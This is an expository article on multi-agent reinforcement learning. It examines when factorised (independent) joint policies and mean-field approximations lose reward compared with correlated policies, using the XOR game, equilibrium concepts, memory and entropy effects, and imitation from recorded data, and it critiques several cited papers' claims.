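# Mean-field and independent-action approximations in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when a factorised joint policy is a reasonable assumption

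## Joint policies and the assumption that agents act independently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Typical examples are warehouse robots, players in a video game, cars on a road and automated traders in a market.

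An agent's policy gives each available action a probability. For a group of agents, a single joint policy can give a probability to every combination of actions, or each agent can have its own policy and choose its action independently of the other agents. Most methods use separate policies because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Mean-field methods simplify further by replacing the other agents with an average over the population. Both simplifications are assumptions about the problem, and whether they do harm depends on the task, how the agents learn and what they can observe.

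### The Markov game and the joint policy

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, all agents observe the current state s and simultaneously choose an action each, forming the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and gives each agent i the reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). Agent i's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

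In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, and in a general-sum game they are unrestricted. With a single agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the model used in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) traces all the difficulty of the multi-agent case to two substitutions. The action becomes a tuple, with each agent controlling one coordinate, and the reward becomes a list with one number per agent.

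A joint policy π(a | s) gives, for each state, a probability to every joint action. It is a product policy, or factorised policy, when those probabilities are products of one distribution per agent:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

Any other joint policy is a correlated policy. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) present the formula as a consequence of assuming that agents act independently, and they define the expected return so that it also covers correlated policies.

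A product policy needs far fewer entries than a full joint policy. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, a table of the joint policy needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries per state, while a product policy needs 10 × 5 = 50. Neural networks can reduce the storage, but Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that exploring the joint actions may still take a great deal of data as the number of agents grows. The exponential growth occurs when each new agent adds decisions of its own. Albrecht and colleagues note that if the agents divide up a fixed set of decisions, adding agents leaves the number of joint actions unchanged.

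### The XOR game

A very small game can show most of the problems with assuming that agents act independently. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, once, and both receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
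|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 1 | 0 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2, respectively, play 0. Under a product policy, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 1, q = 0 and at p = 0, q = 1, so a product policy can solve the game by always playing one of these two solutions.

A product policy cannot alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). A joint policy that plays each of them half the time also earns 1. Each agent then plays 0 half the time, but if the two draw independently with those same odds, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time and the expected reward falls to ½. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) describes this limitation in terms of matrices. The matrix of two agents' joint probabilities under a product policy is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. The alternating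 policy's matrix has ½ in two opposite corners and 0 elsewhere, so it has rank two. The usual measure of this kind of dependence is total correlation, which is zero exactly when the actions are independent.

Independent agents can therefore earn the full reward in the XOR game, but only with less varied behaviour than a correlated joint policy allows. The difference matters when the agents have to imitate varied behaviour, stay unpredictable to an opponent or adapt to a partner.

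### Three restrictions that papers run together

Statements such as "the agents act independently" or "the policies are decentralised" may refer to any of three restrictions, which are logically separate.

Whether a joint policy factorises depends on the information it is conditioned on. Suppose that both agents in the XOR game see the same fair coin before they act. Agent 1 copies the coin (heads is 0, tails is 1) and agent 2 does the opposite. Given the outcome of the coin, the policy is deterministic and therefore a product. To an observer who cannot see the coin, the agents play each of the two solutions half the time and always coordinate. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) derives the general form, in which each agent computes its action from its own observation, a public signal and some private noise. When the observations and the signal are fixed,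 only the private noise is random, and it is independent across agents, so the joint distribution is a product. Averaging over the signal gives a mixture of products, which can reproduce the XOR policy exactly. A shared random seed or a traffic light can also serve as the public signal.

Under decentralised execution, each agent acts only on its own observations, so agent i's policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), or a function of its observation history. This is a different restriction from requiring agents to act independently, as a variant of the XOR game shows. Suppose the game pays 1 only if the actions differ and agent 1's action matches the coin. If both agents see the coin, the product policy of the previous paragraph still earns 1. If only agent 1 sees it, agent 2 has to guess and no policy earns more than ½. The agents draw their actions independently in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from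 agent 2 not seeing the coin.

A shared policy is one that all agents use and that does not take an agent's identity as an input. Let α be the probability that it plays 0 in the XOR game. The two agents draw separately from the same distribution, so the expected reward is 2α(1 − α), which peaks at ½ when α = ½. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can reach 1. The public coin does not help, because both agents see the same result and so still draw from the same distribution. The loss can be much larger with more agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an even number n of agents who earn 1 only if the first half play 0 and the second half play 1, or the reverse. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is about 0.2 per cent for ten agents.

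A simple remedy is to give the shared network the agent's number as an extra input, so that the agents share parameters without sharing a policy. Fu and colleagues tested this on a game called Bridge, in which two agents must cross the same narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait for the other. Over three training runs, the shared policy scored −0.64 on average, while the version with agent numbers and fully separate networks both scored −0.48, the optimum. They also tested the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles from a video game. On the map where five marines face six, adding the agent number raised the median win rate from 35.3 to 89.1 per cent. On the map MMM2 it made no real difference (92.3 without, 90.6 with), and fully separate networks reached only 13.0 per cent, probably because they have more parameters to train. These battles differ from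 the XOR game in many ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to symmetry, but the results are reason enough to check whether the network receives an agent number before blaming factorisation for a failure.

### Where independence enters an algorithm

The independence assumption is most visible in how actions are sampled. At each step the program draws one action per agent, each from its own distribution and with its own random numbers. This remains true if one large network reads every agent's observations and outputs a separate distribution for each agent. The controller is then centralised, but its joint policy is still a product of the per-agent distributions.

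Training brings the assumption in again. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters along the average of ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after joint action a in state s. For a product policy the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log π(a | s) = log π₁(a₁ | s) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | s). The update for agent i therefore needs only the gradient of its own term:

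gradient for agent i = average of ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) × Qᵢ(s, a)

Under a product policy, the value Qᵢ may still depend on every agent's actions. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists several well-known algorithms, including MADDPG and COMA, that train with a joint value function but assume a product policy. A centralised value function is therefore not evidence that the agents can correlate their actions.

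Updating the agents separately is a further step. In independent learning each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. From agent i's point of view the chance of reaching state s′ is then an average over what the others might do:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ of T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × product over j ≠ i of πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i. The formula includes the other agents' policies, so the environment that agent i faces changes whenever they learn. Wen and colleagues stress that a factorised policy is different from independent learning. Independent learners who share no signal always end up with a product policy, but one can also train a product policy jointly. The appeal of learning separately is speed. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central learning on a grid where two agents, each with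 six actions, collect items. Each independent learner explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36. Both approaches found the optimal joint policy, but the independent learners found it sooner.

The assumption also appears in models of other agents. An agent that predicts its partners with π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) assumes their actions are independent of its own, whereas π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) allows for dependence. Wen and colleagues advocate the conditional form, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, use a similar one to imitate recorded behaviour. Both call the independent form vulnerable because it ignores the agents' influence on one another. Wen and colleagues' example is a game in which one agent controls x and receives xy, while the other controls y and receives −xy. Gradient learners circle the equilibrium forever.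 But the equilibrium, x = y = 0, is a product policy, so the example shows a fault in the training dynamics and doesn't settle whether product policies are expressive enough.

A conditional model does not by itself correlate the agents' actions, because the dependence exists only in each agent's model of the others. In the method of Liu and colleagues, agent i draws a guess about the others' actions from its own model and conditions on that guess. Suppose two such agents play the XOR game, and each guesses that its partner will play 0 or 1 with equal probability and then does the opposite. The two guesses are drawn separately, so the actions are independent and match half the time.

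These distinctions are about as old as the field. Tan's 1993 conference paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared hunters who learned independently to chase prey on a grid with hunters who shared what they saw, their past episodes or their learned policies. Sharing policies or episodes sped up learning, and on tasks that needed two hunters, cooperating agents could do much better than independent ones, although they might start slowly. Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) set out the cooperative Markov game with one common reward and examined how agents could coordinate through conventions or learning. Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) distinguished learners who ignore the other agents from learners who estimate the value of joint actions. In centralised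 training with decentralised execution, now a common compromise, agents may train on the full state and everyone's actions, but each then acts on its own observations. This approach dates from the mid-2010s, and Fu and colleagues credit it to papers by Foerster, Gupta, Lowe and their co-workers in 2016 and 2017.

### Two meanings of "mean field"

The phrase "mean field" has two senses, both of which come from one calculation in physics. A magnet contains a huge number of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to line up with its neighbours. To make the problem solvable, physicists replace each spin's neighbours with their average, m. Each spin then responds only to m, so the spins are independent of one another and their joint distribution is a product of single-spin distributions. For consistency, m must equal the average that these independent spins produce, and this condition determines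 its value.

In statistics and machine learning, a mean-field approximation is a product of independent distributions. Mean-field variational inference approximates a distribution that is too complicated to compute by searching for the closest distribution of the form q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ). In this sense, every factorised policy is a mean-field approximation to some joint policy.

Work on large populations of agents has kept track of the population's average behaviour. Carmona and Laurière describe a representative agent that interacts with the distribution of states and actions across the population, instead of with each other agent individually as in the full game. With 5 actions, five fractions describe the population's actions, whether it has ten members or a million. One distribution can serve for every agent because the agents are assumed to be symmetric.

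Neither sense implies the other. Carmona and Laurière point out that common sources of randomness can keep even an infinitely large population correlated, so an average can stand in for the other agents while their actions remain dependent. Independent play can also reduce the reward when the average is exact. Consider a ten-agent relative of the XOR game that pays 1 when exactly five agents play 0. The reward depends only on the fraction who play 0, so the population average contains all the information needed to calculate it. But if all ten agents draw independently from one shared policy, their best option is to play 0 with probability one half, which produces exactly five 0s with probability 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent.

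### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so solutions are defined by whether any agent would gain by changing its policy. Let Uᵢ(π) be agent i's expected return under the joint policy π, and let π₋ᵢ be the other agents' policies. A best response for agent i is a policy that maximises Uᵢ while π₋ᵢ stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-step game has at least one. If the agents can follow a common random signal, the corresponding concept is a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by departing from what the signal assigns to it.

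Exploitability measures how far a policy is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the most that any one agent can gain by deviating alone:

exploitability(π) = largest value over i of (best Uᵢ against π₋ᵢ − Uᵢ(π))

The largest gain any agent can get by changing only its own policy is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some authors add up or average the agents' gains instead, so values are comparable only when the definitions match. Albrecht and colleagues describe a test for equilibrium that also yields the largest gain. For each agent, the test holds the other agents' policies fixed, solves the resulting single-agent problem, and compares the solution's return with that of the agent's current policy. In a large game, one has to train the deviating agent by reinforcement learning, which may miss the best deviation, so the result is only a lower bound.

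In the XOR game, suppose that both agents play 0 with probability 0.9. Each has an expected reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An agent that switched to always playing 1 would expect 0.9, so the exploitability is 0.72. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them the agents earn 1, and in the third both play 0 with probability ½ and earn ½ on average. The exploitability of the third is zero because either action earns ½ on average against such a partner, but the agents earn only half of what they could.

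Low exploitability can also be misleading. Albrecht and colleagues give a game in which agent 1 chooses A or B and agent 2 chooses C or D. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where each agent receives a reward of 100. At (B, D) each receives 1. Agent 1 would lose by switching alone and agent 2 would gain 1, so the exploitability is 1, and it would still be 1 if the equilibrium reward were a million. Low exploitability means that no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, but it does not measure what the agents could gain by changing their policies together.

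## Whether the best cooperative policy factorises

Two agents in the XOR game can earn the full reward without correlating their actions, because each can commit to its half of one solution. More generally, in every cooperative problem where all agents see the state, at least one of the best joint policies is a product policy. This result can fail when agents have little memory, share one policy, receive a bonus for acting randomly or must stay within a cost limit.

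### When every agent sees the state

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return when the team takes joint action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. If the team draws its joint action from π(a | s), its expected return is

sum over a of π(a | s) × Q*(s, a)

If the team acts optimally after the current step, the expected return of a joint policy in state s is a weighted average of the values Q*(s, a), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The team reaches the largest value by always taking the joint action that has it, a* = (a₁*, …, aₙ*). This deterministic joint policy is a product policy, because if each agent i plays aᵢ* with probability 1, the product of the agents' probabilities is 1 for a* and 0 for every other joint action. In a problem with a last step, the argument applies to that step first and then to each earlier one. With an endless horizon and discounted rewards, playing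 such a maximising joint action in every state is the standard optimal policy of a Markov decision process.

Suppose that in some state (0, 0) is worth 3, (1, 1) is worth 2 and a mismatch is worth −1. A team that splits its time evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1) averages 2.5, while a team that always plays (0, 0) gets 3. If (1, 1) were also worth 3, the mixture would average 3, the same as the deterministic policy.

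A factorised policy can be optimal even when rewards are not additive over time or across agents. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards with diminishing returns, such as those of drones that monitor traffic. A second drone over the same road at the same time adds nothing, and checking the road again adds little until the information goes out of date. The reward depends on every drone's whole path, so the drones' current positions are not enough to choose the next move. Adding the full history to the state and giving the reward at the end turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. The argument above then gives the paper's lemma that some deterministic product policy is optimal, even among policies that correlate actions.

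That policy needs every drone to know where all the others are and have been, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. For a practical algorithm, Zolfimoselo and colleagues let each drone use only its own recent positions, and they can guarantee at most half of the optimal return. The product form by itself does not reduce the achievable return, so the weaker guarantee comes from optimising the drones one after another with limited information.

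Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) state a closely related result as Theorem 2 of *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*: for any correlated joint policy, there is a product policy with the same value in every state. The proof uses the joint actions with the highest and lowest value in each state under the correlated policy. Always playing the highest-value actions does at least as well as the correlated policy, and always playing the lowest-value ones does at most as well. Expected value changes continuously with the agents' probabilities, so some product policy in between matches the correlated policy exactly. Someone who wants high reward would use the highest-value actions rather than match the correlated policy. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, but in the paper's experiments each agent acts on its own history, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

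These results establish that a good product policy exists, but not that agents that train separately will find it, because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, treating the team as one decision-maker preserves the optimal value but does not specify which optimum each agent will pick.

### When agents see different things

Agents with private observations usually earn less than a central controller that sees everything. To isolate the effect of correlation, the comparison has to hold the agents' information fixed. Suppose that each agent sees its own observation oᵢ and that all agents also see a random signal ω, which is unrelated to the state and to anyone's observation. Like the public coin in the XOR game, such a signal makes the joint policy a mixture of product policies:

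π(a | o) = sum over ω of P(ω) × π₁(a₁ | o₁, ω) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, ω)

The team's expected return is the average of the returns of these product policies, so at least one value of ω gives a return no lower than the average. The agents can agree on that value in advance and ignore the signal.

The remaining policy may still have agents that randomise independently. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the team's return is linear in agent 1's action probabilities for each observation, so agent 1 can switch to a single best action for each observation without lowering the return. Repeating this for each agent in turn gives a deterministic joint policy in which each agent acts on its own observation alone, and the team earns at least as much as under the original correlated policy. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove this for one-step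 team problems.

The signal must carry no information about the problem. A traffic light on a fixed timer meets this condition, but a light that senses queues does not, because drivers learn about the traffic from it. In the variant of the XOR game in which agent 1 must match the coin, the coin is part of the problem, so the agents cannot fix its value in advance.

The argument extends to many steps if agents remember what they have seen and done. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, allow a hidden state, private observations and any joint randomisation over policies. They show that random draws over deterministic decentralised policies can reproduce the frequencies of histories and actions that this randomisation produces. Expected return depends only on those frequencies, so again one of the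 deterministic policies does at least as well as the mixture.

If the agents have useful information in common, they can use it in their policies and still act independently. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) describes this with an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information and tells each agent which function to apply to its private observation. This turns the team's problem into a single-agent one and makes the search smaller. Suppose two agents each see one common bit and one private bit and choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 deterministic rules, so there are 256 pairs to try. The coordinator can treat each value of the common bit separately and try 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of functions for each, or 32 in all.

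A central program that sees everyone's observations before drawing the actions can do more than a shared signal allows. In the CHSH game, two separated players each receive a random bit, and they win if their answers differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise. With a shared coin, they can win at most three times in four, for example by always giving the same answer. A program that sees both bits can always win, even while each player's answer, taken alone, is a fair coin toss whatever the bits are. This policy looks decentralised if one inspects the players separately, but no shared coin can produce it. Deshpande and Kulkarni examine a similar estimation problem and find that quantum entanglement can recover part of this advantage for some settings of the problem. For ordinary software, a joint policy that takes all observations as input is not a fair benchmark for agents that will have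 to act apart.

### Agents with too little memory

The argument about fixing the signal assumes that the agents can carry out the policy that remains, but agents without memory may be unable to. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look the same to both agents. The team receives a reward of R if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second. Any other joint action gives a reward of −R. After a success, the team moves to the other state.

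Suppose the agents cannot remember anything, not even how many steps have passed. If each chooses A or B by tossing its own fair coin, they play the right pair of actions a quarter of the time, and the team's average reward is −R/2 per step. No independent memoryless policy does better from both starting states. If the agents share a coin and play AA on heads and BB on tails, they play the right pair half the time and their average reward is 0. This gap of R/2 per step grows without bound as R increases.

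Tossing a shared coin at each step amounts to choosing a whole sequence of tosses at random. One such sequence, which alternates heads and tails beginning with heads, is ideal for a team that starts in the first state, because it earns R at every step. To follow it without the coin, each agent must know whether the current step is odd or even, but a memoryless agent cannot tell. With one bit of memory each, the agents can alternate between A and B and earn R per step, far more than they earned with the shared coin.

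Bernstein and colleagues prove that, for a given starting state, a finite amount of extra memory always allows agents without a shared signal to do at least as well as agents with one. They leave open how much memory this takes. A designer whose agents act only on their current observation should therefore try a step counter or a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) before adding a mechanism to correlate actions.

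### Entropy bonuses and cost limits

Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that agents keep exploring. The bonus is a temperature τ multiplied by the entropy of the policy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. The objective is then no longer linear in the action probabilities, and its optimum is never deterministic. In each state the best joint policy is

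π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

where Q now includes future bonuses. This is a product across agents only if Q(s, a) is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action, plus a term that depends on the state alone. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the condition works in both directions. It fails whenever the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does, which is the usual reason for needing coordination at all.

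We can calculate the loss in the XOR game. The table gives the average reward, without the bonus, of the best joint policy and the best product policy at several temperatures.

| Temperature τ | Best joint policy | Best product policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At τ = 0.5 or above, the best product policy is for both agents to toss fair coins, because the entropy bonus outweighs the reward they would gain by committing to one solution. Below 0.5, the best product policy favours one of the two solutions, and the loss of reward soon becomes small as τ falls. More generally, restricting the agents to product policies lowers the best achievable value of the full objective at a single step by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of joint actions. The problem therefore becomes less serious as training lowers the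 temperature, provided that the agents have not already settled on a poor joint policy.

Wang and colleagues trained two agents to steer a point towards any of four symmetrically placed goals, where the point moves only if both agents choose the same direction. A central controller with an entropy bonus learned to visit all four goals. FOP, an earlier algorithm that assumes the optimum factorises, did not learn any sensible joint behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that independent policies were not expressive enough. However, a product policy could get as much reward by always heading for the same goal, though with less variety. The XOR calculation suggests another reason for the failure, which is that under a strong enough bonus, acting randomly and independently can score better than committing to a goal.

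The proof also fails when there is a limit on some other long-term quantity, such as energy use, because the best component of a mixture may exceed the limit even though the mixture as a whole respects it. Suppose playing 1 in the XOR game uses a unit of energy, and each agent may use at most half a unit on average. A shared coin that chooses between (0, 1) and (1, 0) satisfies the limit and earns 1. Independent agents that each play 1 at most half the time cannot earn more than ½ on average. Khan and Subramanian point out that teams with such constraints generally need joint randomisation for Lagrangian duality to give the right answer. Lagrangian duality replaces a limit with a penalty for each unit used. Fairness rules, energy budgets and caps on average risk are all limits of this kind. If the game repeats and the limit applies to the average over time, agents that can count steps can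 take turns playing 1 instead of using a shared coin.

### One policy for every agent

Requiring all agents to use the same policy may also rule out the corner of the probability space that the proof relies on. This is why shared policies in the XOR game have the ceiling of ½ that Fu and colleagues proved.

Tasks that require a fixed number of agents to act have the same difficulty. Suppose that exactly 2 of 5 drones must climb to relay a signal, and the drones have nothing to tell them apart. If each climbs with probability p, the chance that exactly two do so is

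10 × p² × (1 − p)³

If exactly two of five drones must climb, and each climbs independently with the same probability p, they succeed with probability 10p²(1 − p)³. This is largest at p = 2/5, where it equals 0.3456. If the drones can have different policies, the first two can always climb and the other three can always stay down, which succeeds every time. This is a product policy, and it needs no communication or shared randomness. When N agents share one policy and exactly one must volunteer, the best chance of success falls towards about 0.37 as N grows. When exactly half must volunteer, it falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

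Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, use the 2-of-5 task to argue that independent policies face a "policy-side bottleneck". They describe 0.3456 as the best that independent policies can achieve, and contrast it with a central controller that picks two drones deterministically. But the controller's deterministic choice is itself a product policy, and their formula gives every drone the same p, so the shortfall comes from requiring the drones' policies to be identical.

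### Action-Graph Policies and the top-K experiment

Gupta and colleagues claim more broadly that independent execution is "structurally suboptimal", meaning that some cooperative problems have a deterministic optimal joint policy that independent agents cannot carry out. In their appendix, they first consider a game in which two agents receive a reward of 1 for matching actions, but they acknowledge in the proof that independent agents can solve it by always playing (0, 0). They then add a state that neither agent can see, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and give a reward of 1 only if both actions equal it. Independent policies then get at most ½ on average, compared with 1 for a policy that sees the state.

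Correlating the agents' actions would not close that gap, which exists because they can't see the hidden state. Without that information, any joint policy earns half the probability it gives to (0, 0) plus half the probability it gives to (1, 1), which is again at most ½.

A second theorem concerns value decomposition, a family of methods that train a joint value function and then let each agent maximise its own part of it. The theorem's example reuses the earlier values of 3 for (0, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and −1 for a mismatch. Gupta and colleagues split these values into individual and pairwise parts so that each agent's own part favours action 1, and the team chooses (1, 1). This is a weakness of choosing actions from the individual parts alone. The optimum (0, 0) is still a deterministic product policy, so a better rule for choosing each agent's action would fix it.

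Their method creates a node for every pair of an agent and an action, and computes the node's features from that agent's observation. An attention network, which learns how much weight each node should give to the others, passes information among the nodes. Each agent then receives a summary, its coordination context, and chooses an action from its own observation and that summary. Because the contexts are a deterministic function of everyone's observations, the agents' choices are independent once those observations are fixed, and the paper writes the joint policy as a product. The method therefore relaxes decentralised execution, since agents exchange information before acting, but it does not correlate the sampling of their actions.

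The main experiment tests this on a task with six agents. Each agent receives a private signal drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which could stand for its battery level. The team earns 1 if only the two agents with the highest signals act, and −1 otherwise. Gupta and colleagues calculate that independent policies can succeed at most 32.9 per cent of the time. The baselines' success rates ranged from 23.2 per cent (QMIX, a value-decomposition method) to 45.0 per cent (DCG, which models pairs of agents), while action-graph policies succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time.

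The ceiling again comes from a formula in which every agent has the same probability of acting, but here it also holds when agents use different policies. An agent gains more from acting the higher its own signal is, so its best rule is to act when the signal exceeds some threshold. If two agents have different thresholds, moving both to the average never lowers the team's chance of success, whatever signals the other four receive. A common threshold t is therefore optimal, and exactly two of the six signals exceed it with probability 15 × (1 − t)² × t⁴, which peaks at 0.329 when t = 2/3. A shared random signal does not help, because for each of its values the agents follow a policy subject to the same ceiling.

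If every agent sees all six signals, each can check whether its own is among the top two and act accordingly, so the team always succeeds with a deterministic product policy. The whole gap between 0.329 and 1 therefore comes from sharing private signals, not from correlated sampling. The trained policies also used deterministic greedy actions during evaluation, so there was no sampling to correlate.

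This also explains the one baseline that scored above the ceiling, DCG at 45.0 per cent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this result to stochastic policies, finite samples and centralised training signals. Deterministic evaluation rules out stochastic policies, and centralised training cannot lift agents above a limit on what they can do at run time. By their description, however, DCG passes learned messages between agents at test time, so the ceiling for agents that know only their own signals does not apply to it.

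In two ablations, one removing the links between different agents and the other removing the whole graph, performance fell to about the level of the baselines. Both changes also cut off the other agents' signals. The experiment lacks a plain product policy that receives all six signals as input. Comparing against such a policy would show whether the graph itself adds anything beyond the information it carries.

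The paper also measures the advantage theoretically, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In its example, one of N agents must act, and the target policy picks that agent uniformly at random. The paper states that every independent policy has a divergence of at least log N from this target, but its own calculation gives a smaller figure for the policy in which each agent acts with probability 1/N. For three agents, that divergence is 0.81, below log 3 (about 1.10). The paper's weaker bound, 1 − 1/N, does hold.

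The example raises another problem for their method. Its agents observe nothing, so the contexts are constant and an action-graph policy reduces to an ordinary product policy. The proof avoids this by supplying a shared random choice of agent, which the network, as described, cannot generate. A policy in which agent 1 always acts also earns the full reward, so the divergence measures how well a policy reproduces the random choice of agent, not how much return it loses.

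Gupta and colleagues also report the highest final return for their method on all six of the particle environments they tested, which are small simulated worlds where agents move, communicate or chase one another. These results are open to the same question. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and the other can move but does not know the target. The baselines must learn to send that information through the game's communication channel, whereas the action graph can pass it directly from the speaker's observation to the listener's policy. This advantage is misleading unless the deployed agents will have such a link.

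## Imitation and recorded data with several good joint actions

A team that wants the highest return can settle on one good joint action, so using a product policy usually doesn't lower its return. Imitation is harder, because the team has to produce each joint action about as often as the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators alternated between (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the XOR game, no product policy can match them. Agents that learn to maximise return from logged data have the same difficulty, because their algorithms keep them close to the recorded behaviour.

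### The closest product policy

The usual way to imitate is behaviour cloning, in which each agent learns to predict its demonstrator's action from the recorded observation. Fix a state, and let P(a) be the share of the data in which the demonstrators took joint action a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to a policy Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over a of P(a) × log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to joint actions that are common in the data. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Behaviour cloning maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions. This is equivalent to minimising D(P ‖ Q), because the other term in the divergence depends only on P.

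Now suppose that Q is a product policy with a distribution qᵢ for each agent, so that log₂ Q is a sum over agents. Let Pᵢ be agent i's marginal, meaning how often it takes each action in the data whatever the others do, and let H stand for entropy. The average of −log₂ qᵢ(aᵢ) over the data equals H(Pᵢ) + D(Pᵢ ‖ qᵢ), so

D(P ‖ Q) = [H(P₁) + … + H(Pₙ) − H(P)] + D(P₁ ‖ q₁) + … + D(Pₙ ‖ qₙ)

The expression in brackets is the total correlation of the data. It does not depend on qᵢ, and all the other terms vanish when qᵢ = Pᵢ. The closest product policy therefore copies each agent's marginal, and the remaining gap is the total correlation, however large the network and the dataset.

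In XOR data split evenly between the two solutions, each agent's marginal has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the joint distribution. The gap is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. As in the earlier calculation, sampling from the product of the marginals succeeds half the time.

The loss is larger in the permutation game, which Fu and colleagues define as the XOR game for n agents. Each agent has n actions, and the team earns 1 only if all the agents choose different ones. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. If the data cover those 24 evenly, each agent's marginal is uniform, with an entropy of 2 bits, and the joint entropy is log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. The marginal entropies sum to 8 bits, so the gap is about 3.4 bits, and the product of the marginals succeeds with probability 24/256, about 9 per cent. With ten agents, the gap is 11.4 bits and the success rate is below 0.04 per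 cent.

The poor result comes from the objective. When Fu and colleagues trained independent policies to maximise reward in the four-player game, each run settled on a single permutation. Only their autoregressive policies, in which each agent sees the actions already chosen, learned all 24 permutations.

In both games the success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total correlation. For any data, Jensen's inequality makes this value a lower bound on how often the product of the marginals gives a joint action that occurs in the data. A total correlation of 0.1 bits guarantees that this happens at least 93 per cent of the time. The total correlation is zero if the demonstrators always resolve a tie in the same way, and it shrinks if they usually do. With nine (0, 1) demonstrations for every (1, 0), it is 0.47 bits and the cloned agents succeed 82 per cent of the time.

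Agents that always take their most common action would do better still on that uneven data, since they would always play (0, 1). But this rule can also do worse than sampling. If exactly one of three agents must volunteer, and each does so in a third of the demonstrations, agents that sample from their marginals succeed 44 per cent of the time. Agents that take their most common action never volunteer, so they never succeed.

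### The reverse divergence

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, D(Q ‖ P), which averages over the policy's joint actions instead of those in the data. It is infinite if Q ever takes a joint action that is absent from the data. In the XOR game, the only product policies that never take (0, 0) or (1, 1) are the one that always plays (0, 1) and the one that always plays (1, 0). In the permutation game, an agent that randomised between two actions would sometimes duplicate another agent's choice, so again only deterministic policies have a finite divergence.

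| Data | Closest product policy, forward divergence | Closest product policy, reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, two solutions | Copies the marginals: 1 bit, 50% success | Plays one solution: 1 bit, 100% success |
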